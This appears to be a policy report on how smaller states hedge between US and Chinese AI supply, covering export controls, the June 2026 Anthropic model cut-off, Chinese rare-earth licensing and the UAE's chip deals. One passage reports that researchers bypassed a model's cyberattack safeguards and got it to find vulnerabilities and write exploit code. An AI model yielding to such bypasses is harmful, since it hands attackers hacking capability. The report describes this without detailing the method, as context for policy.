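# Smaller States between the United States and China in AI: Trade, Hedging and Safety Coordination

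## The states concerned, their dependence and the meaning of hedging

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Other countries, rich and poor, get these models from abroad, and most also depend on foreign suppliers for the chips and cloud services needed to run them. Because the two powers are rivals and each can restrict what its companies sell, governments elsewhere have begun to consider who supplies their AI and what happens if the supply stops, much as they do with oil or gas. The safety of the models also affects these countries, but their governments have little influence over the companies that train them.

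Many of these governments now speak of "sovereign AI". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, uses the term to mean a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. This is much less than self-sufficiency, which Chatham House considers out of reach even for the United States and China because the supply chains run through too many countries.

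### Which states

Size and wealth are poor guides to which states depend on others. Germany and Japan are rich and India is very large, yet none of them has a company that trains frontier models. Here, a smaller state is any state other than the United States and China that hosts no frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classes a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to published outside estimates. The threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier AI.

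France and Canada are borderline cases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the frontier. The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind is based in London and works on Google's frontier models, but Google bought the laboratory in 2014, for around $500 million according to Chatham House. Schwab and colleagues count the UK among the states without a frontier developer, and that seems right for most purposes. British law can apply to the laboratory's offices and staff, but its American parent company decides which models to release and to whom, under American export rules.

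The test has two weaknesses. Developers often don't disclose their training compute (the processing power used to train a model), so a state's status can depend on an outsider's estimate. A fixed threshold will also fall further behind the frontier as training gets cheaper. Mistral could cross 10²⁶ operations next year without getting any closer to the best American models.

AI middle powers are smaller states with enough market, industry or regional influence to affect how others supply, use or regulate AI. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what makes a middle power, and writers on AI have often used the term to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues study twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union and Taiwan, which range from Kenya to France on a composite score of economic, military, diplomatic and technical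 strength. They drop the wealth criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the strictest duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

### From minerals to applications

The AI supply chain starts with the minerals used in chips, magnets and batteries, and their supply is often concentrated in China. Japan is seeking a trade agreement in South America partly to depend less on Chinese rare earths, according to the political scientist Lai-Ha Chan (2026). According to Chatham House, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures processors for designers such as the American firm Nvidia. South Korea is a leader in high-bandwidth memory, the fast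 memory that sits beside those processors.

The finished chips go into data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and a connection to the grid. According to the consultancy BCG, when somebody types a question into a chatbot, the application passes it to a model, which runs on a cloud company's machines, and those machines use specialised chips in a data centre. A user in Lisbon or Nairobi may see only a local app, while everything underneath it belongs to someone else.

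Smaller states control several of the tightest bottlenecks in the lower part of this chain. The United States and China dominate the upper part, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and BCG give recent figures on their lead.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | over 50 GW | 31 GW | EU: 12 GW | BCG |
| Capital spending by the top technology companies, 2025 | over $400 billion | $63 billion | no figure | BCG |
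| Private investment in AI, 2025 | about $286 billion | $12.4 billion | no figure | Brookings |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea: 8 | Brookings |

Data-centre capacity covers every kind of computing, so it makes China look closer to the United States in AI than it is. The research firm Exponential View, which BCG cites, converted each country's stock of AI processors into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, and put American AI computing power at about eight times China's. The investment gap, by contrast, overstates the American lead, because the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs. South Korea's science ministry took the model counts from the research group Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, which is a lower standard than "frontier". South Korea can therefore rank third in the world without having a frontier developer. Brookings finds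 the Korean models impressive for the money but still behind the best American and Chinese ones.

Forecasts put American cloud revenue at $467 billion a year by 2028, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon taking close to two-thirds of it. Chatham House describes most other nations as almost entirely dependent on US providers for cloud services.

A choice at one layer also limits the choices at the next. Most software written for Nvidia's chips will not run on the Ascend chips made by China's Huawei until programmers rewrite it. Companies outside the two powers can still mix American and Chinese parts at tolerable cost, but BCG expects this to get harder as each side tunes its models to its own hardware. BCG advises companies on such decisions and so has some interest in making them sound urgent, but the engineering point holds regardless.

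### Weaponized interdependence

Buying from a dominant supplier is common and not in itself dangerous. An older school of thought held that mutual dependence discourages coercion, because a state that cuts off its customers also hurts itself. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, its best-known theorists, expected global networks to have several centres and the imbalances between them to shrink over time.

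Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argued the opposite. Large networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest, and money, goods and information have to pass through them. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through to learn what its adversaries are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

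A government with the hub on its territory also needs legal jurisdiction over the company that runs it and domestic institutions that allow it to order the company to act. Farrell and Newman compared two networks. The United States and its allies together could both monitor the messaging system through which banks arrange transfers and exclude others from it. In internet communications, the United States could, without asking its allies, require companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut another country off.

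AI supply looks more like the first case than the second. American companies hold the central positions in chip design, cloud services and proprietary models, and export controls let Washington legally cut off access to them. According to Brookings, Washington used those controls on models in June 2026, when a directive led the American developer Anthropic to temporarily suspend two of its models for all users. Cloud companies also know who rents computing from them and how much, so monitoring is possible in principle. That is an inference from the theory, and no one has documented such monitoring on the scale of bank transfers.

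A model that a user has already downloaded no longer passes through anyone's hub. Some hubs are also in smaller states, such as ASML's factories. But US rules reach some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, so the host government does not fully control its own chokepoint.

### What counts as hedging

The terms for how states deal with two rival powers come from international relations and predate the contest over AI. Balancing means joining one power against another that looks too strong or too threatening, mainly through arms and alliances. Bandwagoning means going along with the rising or threatening power in the hope of profit or of being left alone. In the 2000s, scholars noticed that much of Southeast Asia was neither balancing against China nor bandwagoning with it.

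*Meeting the China challenge*, Goh's 2005 study of Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, gives one of the most widely used definitions of hedging. States hedge when they cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality, and instead hold a middle position that avoids openly siding with one power against the other. Goh saw three strands in the conduct of Southeast Asian governments. They encouraged the United States to stay as a counterweight to China. They also dealt closely with China, hoping its leaders would come to accept international rules. And they drew several great powers into regional affairs, so that each would have something to lose from disorder. They aimed to guard against Chinese domination, American withdrawal and regional instability.

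The Malaysian scholar Cheng-Chwee Kuik sees hedging as closer to buying insurance. *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* describes a state that signals that it takes no side, spreads its economic and strategic ties widely, and adopts policies that counteract each other, such as deferring to a power on one matter and defying it on another. Few governments admit to hedging, because the word sounds two-faced and announcing a hedge against a partner tells that partner it is not trusted. Anyone looking for hedging in a national AI strategy therefore has to infer it from contracts and spending.

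Lim and Cooper (2015), in *Reassessing hedging*, argue that this meaning is too broad, since many of the activities it covers require no sacrifice from a state. They reserve the word for signals that leave it unclear how far a state shares a great power's security interests, because that ambiguity involves a trade-off between autonomy and the benefits of taking a side. On their definition, hedging is much rarer than the literature suggests, since many Asian states already have a treaty alliance with the United States or a serious territorial dispute with China. The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* follows the same logic and identifies only Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore as clear hedgers in the region. It excludes the Philippines and Thailand because they are US treaty allies.

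*Hedging as Risk Management* (Haacke and Ciorciari 2022) gives the most useful account of why the disputed definition of hedging matters. If any mixture of engagement and precaution counts, practically every state hedges all the time and the term explains nothing. The paper proposes reserving the term for managing risks, as distinct from responding to a clear threat, which is balancing, or merely pursuing gain.

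Applied to AI, hedging means keeping useful ties to both rivals, and fallbacks in case either is lost, instead of committing to one. This definition is broad, and the objection that a hedge should involve giving something up is fairly strong here. A ministry that rents American cloud services because they are good, and lets its programmers download Chinese models because they are free, has ties to both sides but has given up nothing for them, so it is choosing products on quality and price rather than hedging. Better evidence of a hedge would be spending on a second supplier that the state does not yet need, or a willingness to accept a great power's annoyance.

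### Middle powers after Davos

The argument over the word "hedging" revived in January 2026, when the Canadian prime minister addressed the World Economic Forum. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, said that the rules-based order had ended in a "rupture" and that great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He predicted that allies would "diversify to hedge against uncertainty", but he wanted middle powers to do more than hedge separately. He said they could compete with one another for a great power's favour or combine. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the giant cloud companies).

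A burst of diplomacy followed, including a trade agreement between the EU and India and visits by Carney to India, Japan and Australia. Suzanne Nossel of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs called hedging "the new normal". Chan thinks the word only partly fits. A hedger manoeuvres between two opposed powers, using each as protection against the other. If both have become sources of risk, or if they reach an accommodation without involving other states, there is little room to manoeuvre. On this reading, the middle powers are reducing their dependence on both by relying more on one another. *Rethinking Hedging*, a conference paper from June 2026, argues more broadly that small states hedge against the risks of a fluid and interventionist order as well as the contest between two great powers.

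Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The diplomacy after Davos counts as hedging if the term means insurance against many risks at once, as Kuik defines it, but most of it does not under the older meaning, which requires a position between two rivals. Canada concluded a strategic partnership with China in the days before the speech, which for a close American ally comes close to the older meaning. Its plans for AI, however, rely on a group of democracies and amount to pooling.

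Hedging and pooling can fail for different reasons. Hedging becomes difficult once either power insists on exclusivity, and that risk has grown since the United States launched its AI coalition, Pax Silica, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A pooled effort can survive such a demand and still fail because its members will not pay for it or cannot agree where to put the data centre.

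### Four options

Chatham House sorts the choices open to middle powers into four types. The first is to specialise and become indispensable at one point in the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML. It is hard to predict which point will matter in ten years, and also hard to keep hold of the company, as the sale of DeepMind shows.

A state can also side with one power, or "align" in Chatham House's term. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and offered capital, energy and a useful location in return for advanced models and infrastructure. Aligning is quick and spares a government the expense of running several systems at once, but it shuts the state out of the rival's technology and leaves it exposed if its partner changes its mind.

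States that find this unacceptable and have no equivalent of ASML can share sovereignty. The EU has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers, common research funds and a single AI law. Sharing makes it harder for an outsider to isolate any one member, but the members still rely overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models.

The last option is to hedge, by assembling a national system from several suppliers and building at home only where independence is essential. This takes skilled procurement staff and constant attention to compatibility, and it may arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels. Chatham House gives the example of Japan, which uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Every foreign supplier in this example is American. Japan has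 a useful fallback if it loses its American supply, but this does not place it between the United States and China.

A state can also combine these options. The Netherlands specialises and, as an EU member, shares. Kuik places the UAE among the states that refuse to take sides, while Chatham House treats it as the model of a state that has taken a side. Both can be right, since a government may avoid siding with Washington or Beijing in diplomacy and still depend on Nvidia and OpenAI for its largest data centre.

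## How the United States and China cut off supplies

The United States and China both cut off supplies mainly through export licences. Each government forbids companies to export certain products without its permission, which it can grant, refuse or delay. The United States requires licences for advanced chips and, for eighteen days in June 2026, also required them for two AI models. China requires them for rare earths and other minerals used in hardware. Both governments also claim authority to restrict trade between other countries, so a buyer can lose a supplier even if it has never dealt with either government.

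### Licences, foreign-made goods and private letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls American exports of civilian products that also have military uses. An exporter first checks whether its product is on the agency's control list, and then whether selling it to the buyer's country requires a licence. Even products not on the list can require a licence because of who the buyer is or how the buyer intends to use them. If a licence is needed, the exporter applies to BIS, and officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

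The requirement can still apply after a product has left the United States, both when it is resold from one foreign country to another (a re-export) and when it passes between two users in the same country. It can also apply inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

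The foreign direct product rule extends the system to goods that have never been in the United States. BIS can require a licence for a foreign-made product if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software to make it, or made it in a plant whose main equipment derives from such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American design software and American tools, so a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in a third country may need a licence from Washington. The United States used the rule against Huawei in 2020, after which TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. In 2022 it extended the rule to advanced computing chips bound for China.

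Unlike these rules, which anyone can read in advance, an "is informed" letter is private. In it, BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, and a foreign customer may learn of the letter only when deliveries stop. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee in July 2026 that the other departments that sign off on licences do not have to sign off on these letters (S&P Global, 2026).

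### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which set in advance how much American AI hardware each country could have. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and eighteen close partners, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could buy advanced chips almost freely. The bottom tier, made up of China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, could get almost none.

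All other countries fell in between, including India, Singapore, Israel, the Gulf states and several EU members, such as Poland and Portugal. Each was limited to roughly 50,000 advanced processors through 2027, but its government could raise the limit by reaching a security agreement with Washington. The rule also created the first export controls on model weights, a model's trained parameters. These controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

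On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Lawyers describe what followed in different ways. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Chris McGuire likewise said on the podcast ChinaTalk that the Biden-era controls on models existed but were not enforced. In practice, the tiers and ceilings no longer bind anyone, but the difference could matter later because an unenforced rule is easier to revive than a repealed one.

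The withdrawal left the older chip controls of 2022 and 2023 as the baseline. These require licences for exports to China and to a wider group of countries that American officials saw as possible routes to China, including Vietnam and the Gulf states, which have since negotiated their own terms. No comparable rule remained for models, and Washington imposed its next restriction on a model by letter. Many governments in the middle tier had resented the withdrawn ceilings, but they had at least been able to look up which limits applied to them.

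### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic had been widening foreign access to its most capable models when the letter arrived. In early April 2026 it had given roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, once each met its security requirements. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU body to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

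A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Only a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. In it, he barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

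Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available worldwide.

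American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

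By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had alarmed the government. It had also promised US officials earlier access to future models, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government testing. It made all these promises to the US government, although users in every country had lost access to the models.

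OpenAI faced a milder version of this, without a letter. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models while officials worked out how to test new systems. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked a developer to restrict a model before release. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Quartz (2026) counted 20 partners and quoted a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners". A post on the company's community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, dated the general release to 9 July,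 so most customers, American and foreign, waited about two weeks.

### The security case and the cost to allies

Washington acted after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. If users could make the public version behave like Mythos 5, foreign intelligence services could get a powerful hacking tool for the price of a subscription. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt much of the legal reasoning behind the order but accept that this worry had a factual basis. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's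 own evaluation of the risks.

The general worry is better supported than the worry about this particular technique. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed them. If they were right, the order took a useful tool away from allied hospitals and banks and denied China very little. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so a more dangerous bypass might still have turned up. Lutnick's letter contained no technical explanation, so outsiders could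 not tell how seriously the government took that possibility.

The order was also much broader than its stated legal basis. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, yet he required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not, and Congress was considering a bill to give the agency power to control such use. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never see its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of the model on enough of its answers, a practice known as distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order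 struck down, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later without rejecting the legal theory behind them.

European politicians soon spoke of an American "kill switch". The law professor Théodore Christakis rejects the phrase in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that nobody aimed the order at Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about intent. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months, and in February the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected that officials had singled it out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a wider concern about new models. Either way, foreign users, including citizens of allied states, lost access because of a dispute they had no part in between a government and a company.

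The current formal framework for models is voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access. But S&P Global reported that Kessler told the committee BIS could still restrict the models of a company that didn't use the framework. Foreign governments could once look up their chip ceilings, but they have no equivalent way to check whether their hospitals will get the next model.

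### What other governments did

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays a Telegraph report that Keir Starmer's government spent days lobbying the White House for an exemption to restore British access, and that a source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the later reversal, which applied worldwide, as American officials had indicated it probably would.

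France tried to get a group of countries to negotiate together. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit at Evian that week, led talks with the other leaders and the heads of the AI companies on getting access to the best models through "trusted partners". These partners could have been countries or companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that access was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, and the German chancellor asked for close coordination with Washington, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs Canada's Cohere, said after the discussion of AI rules that "the consensus was we need something". Nine days later, Lutnick approved his first trusted partners, and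 Anthropic announced only American ones.

Macron called the order "strictly nationalist". WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reported his best argument, that American AI firms could lose value if access to their products could be switched off like a light. This old argument for interdependence has some force over several years, as customers look elsewhere, but it gave France little leverage in June. Macron also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

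The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Canada already had a $2.3 billion AI strategy that includes public computing infrastructure. Carney had launched it on 4 June, eight days before the letter, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The European Commission had also proposed its package on technological sovereignty earlier that month. Both plans grew out of an existing worry about dependence, and the cut-off gave their supporters a better example of the risk.

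During the cut-off, these governments mostly asked Washington for access, talked to the companies and promised money. They probably could have done little else in eighteen days, because no one can build a frontier model or a data centre in that time. A country facing a sudden cut-off therefore has to rely on the fallbacks it already has. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to prepare too, by adding the loss of an AI model to their business continuity plans.

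### China's controls on rare earths

China's strongest chokepoint is near the start of the supply chain. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 per cent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, the Chinese Commerce Ministry began to require licences for exports of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. The requirement applies to every destination, so German and Japanese magnet users need Beijing's approval just as American ones do. Officials decide case by case, and they learn from the applications who uses which elements. This gives Beijing a view of the supply network similar to what Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect.

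The ministry went much further on 9 October 2025, adding five elements to the list, along with processing technology, equipment and some battery and graphite products. In *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) it also claimed authority over goods made outside China. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to ship certain magnet materials from one foreign country to another if listed Chinese-controlled rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The same rule applied to sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films. A Japanese firm sending magnets to a Dutch machine builder, for example, could have had to apply to Beijing for a licence. The ministry also extended its restrictions on companies it had listed to any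 subsidiary in which they held at least half the shares.

Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that people called this China's version of the foreign direct product rule. The two rules have a similar reach, but China's 0.1 per cent test depends on what a product contains, while the American rule depends on the technology used to make it. The United States also has a content test, usually with a threshold of 25 per cent. The 0.1 per cent threshold would require manufacturers to trace very small quantities of material through several suppliers, and many firms do not know their suppliers' suppliers.

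Even before most of the October controls took effect, they caused problems in other countries. Magnet exporters held back goods because they weren't sure which licences they needed, shipments waited in ports, and even companies with valid permits delayed deliveries, according to Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year*. ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives, a person familiar with the company said. The Netherlands' control of one stage of the supply chain was therefore vulnerable to Chinese restrictions at an earlier stage.

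China paused the October controls for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. In exchange, Washington promised to suspend a rule that would have extended American export controls to the subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese firms, according to FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025). On 9 November 2026, a day before the pause ran out, China extended it by only two months while talks on a lasting trade deal continued, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. China later granted a similar extension to the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

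| Chinese control | Buyers or sellers affected | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | Buyers in all countries | In force | Global Rift |
| Licences for five more rare earths, plus technology, battery and graphite items (October 2025) | Buyers in all countries | On hold until 10 January 2027 | Global Rift |
| Licences for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | Exporters outside China | On hold until 10 January 2027 | Global Rift |
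| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony (2024) | Buyers in the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users | Global Times |

Smaller states benefited from the pause without having negotiated it, and they could lose it, again without a say, if the talks fail. The April licences look more permanent. After the United States and China reached an understanding on mineral supplies in May 2026, Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute told S&P Global that the wording of the White House factsheet suggested China would keep its licensing system.

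Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'Making China the elephant in the room'* that the G7 countries at Evian depended on both American AI and Chinese supply chains for energy technology. The two dependencies call for different precautions. A manufacturer can store several months' supply of magnets, which gives it time to find another supplier, and a government can pay for the stockpile. But nobody can stockpile a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and Fable 5's users lost access to it the same day the letter arrived.

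## What buyers concede for chips and trade terms

Foreign buyers need the US government's permission to buy Nvidia's best chips, so the government can ask for something in return. It has used this leverage to get companies abroad to drop Chinese suppliers, accept monitoring and invest in America. It has also used the threat of tariffs to get other governments to copy its trade restrictions. The United Arab Emirates has conceded more than most buyers, and its concessions are unusually well documented.

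### G42 leaves its Chinese partners

G42 is Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. At the end of 2023, G42 still had a good deal of business in China. Fortune (2023) reported that it held $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that it had ties to the Chinese genomics group BGI, and that much of its work with Chinese companies was in AI research.

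G42 then removed Huawei's equipment from its operations and moved workloads to Microsoft's cloud. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft also got the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and said that a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal.

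G42 got money and a route to better chips, but it gave up Huawei as a supplier before Washington had settled how many chips G42 could have or for how long. In every later round of bargaining, the UAE could not credibly threaten to buy from Huawei instead.

### The 2025 agreement and the licences

In May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 10-square-mile campus of data centres with 5 gigawatts of capacity. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such campus outside the United States and said its computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Both governments would tighten checks on the identity of those providers' customers.

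The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. According to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, and the analyst firm TrendForce estimated that a server with 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 chips, and the full 5 gigawatts about 2.5 million.

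The Next Web reports that the partnership allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, so filling the campus would take about five years even if Washington approved every shipment. Most of the chips would not go to G42. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* interprets the reported agreements as allowing G42, Oracle, or the two together to acquire 100,000 a year.

Microsoft got the Trump administration's first chip licence for the UAE in September 2025, after agreeing to stricter safeguards. Others had to wait for the UAE to settle what it would invest in the United States, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained about the delay, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. G42's chief executive also promised, in remarks published by Inc. Arabia, that the company would match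 in the United States whatever it builds at home.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. TrendForce estimates that the chips would draw about 70 megawatts, or a third of what the first phase of Stargate needs.

In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic growth, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. He called the system "unprecedented" and said it might spread across Pax Silica, the American AI coalition. G42 says the system would continuously verify where each regulated chip is and who controls it, and would track the work done on it down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The company also screens the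 staff who have access. Much of this was still a plan at the time of the announcement. If it works as described, Washington will be able to monitor a foreign computing hub, as Farrell and Newman's theory predicts, but this time with the host company's consent.

Reports on the Gulf often mix up what governments have announced, what Washington has licensed and what is in operation, and these still differed widely in 2026.

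| Item | Announced or licensed | Delivered, running or spent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | No figure for the whole campus | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Stargate UAE (part of the campus) | 1 GW, at a projected cost of $37.9 billion | 0 MW in July 2026 | Epoch AI |
| G42's own chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s | A "first batch" by May 2026, size undisclosed | U.S. Department of Commerce; Wccftech |
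| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | Licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s in late 2025 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's spending in the UAE | $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of the decade | Over $7.3 billion by the end of 2025 | Semafor |

The rows for G42 and Microsoft can't be added together to get a national total, because the A100 is a much older and weaker chip than the GB300. The entry for G42's deliveries comes from the UAE's embassy in Washington, which gave no number, as reported in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The Microsoft spending reported in Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) includes the company's stake in G42. Epoch AI expected the first two Stargate buildings to start operating around 1 December 2026.

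### The July 2026 rule

In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE. The UAE joined the fighting on the American side. It carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社, 2026).

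On 10 July the Commerce Department loosened its export controls on the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as well as trade, investment and the UAE's own controls on sensitive goods. The war probably sped up a change that both governments already wanted. The UAE also had its own reasons to fight Iran, which was firing missiles at it, so a desire for chips doesn't fully explain why it went to war.

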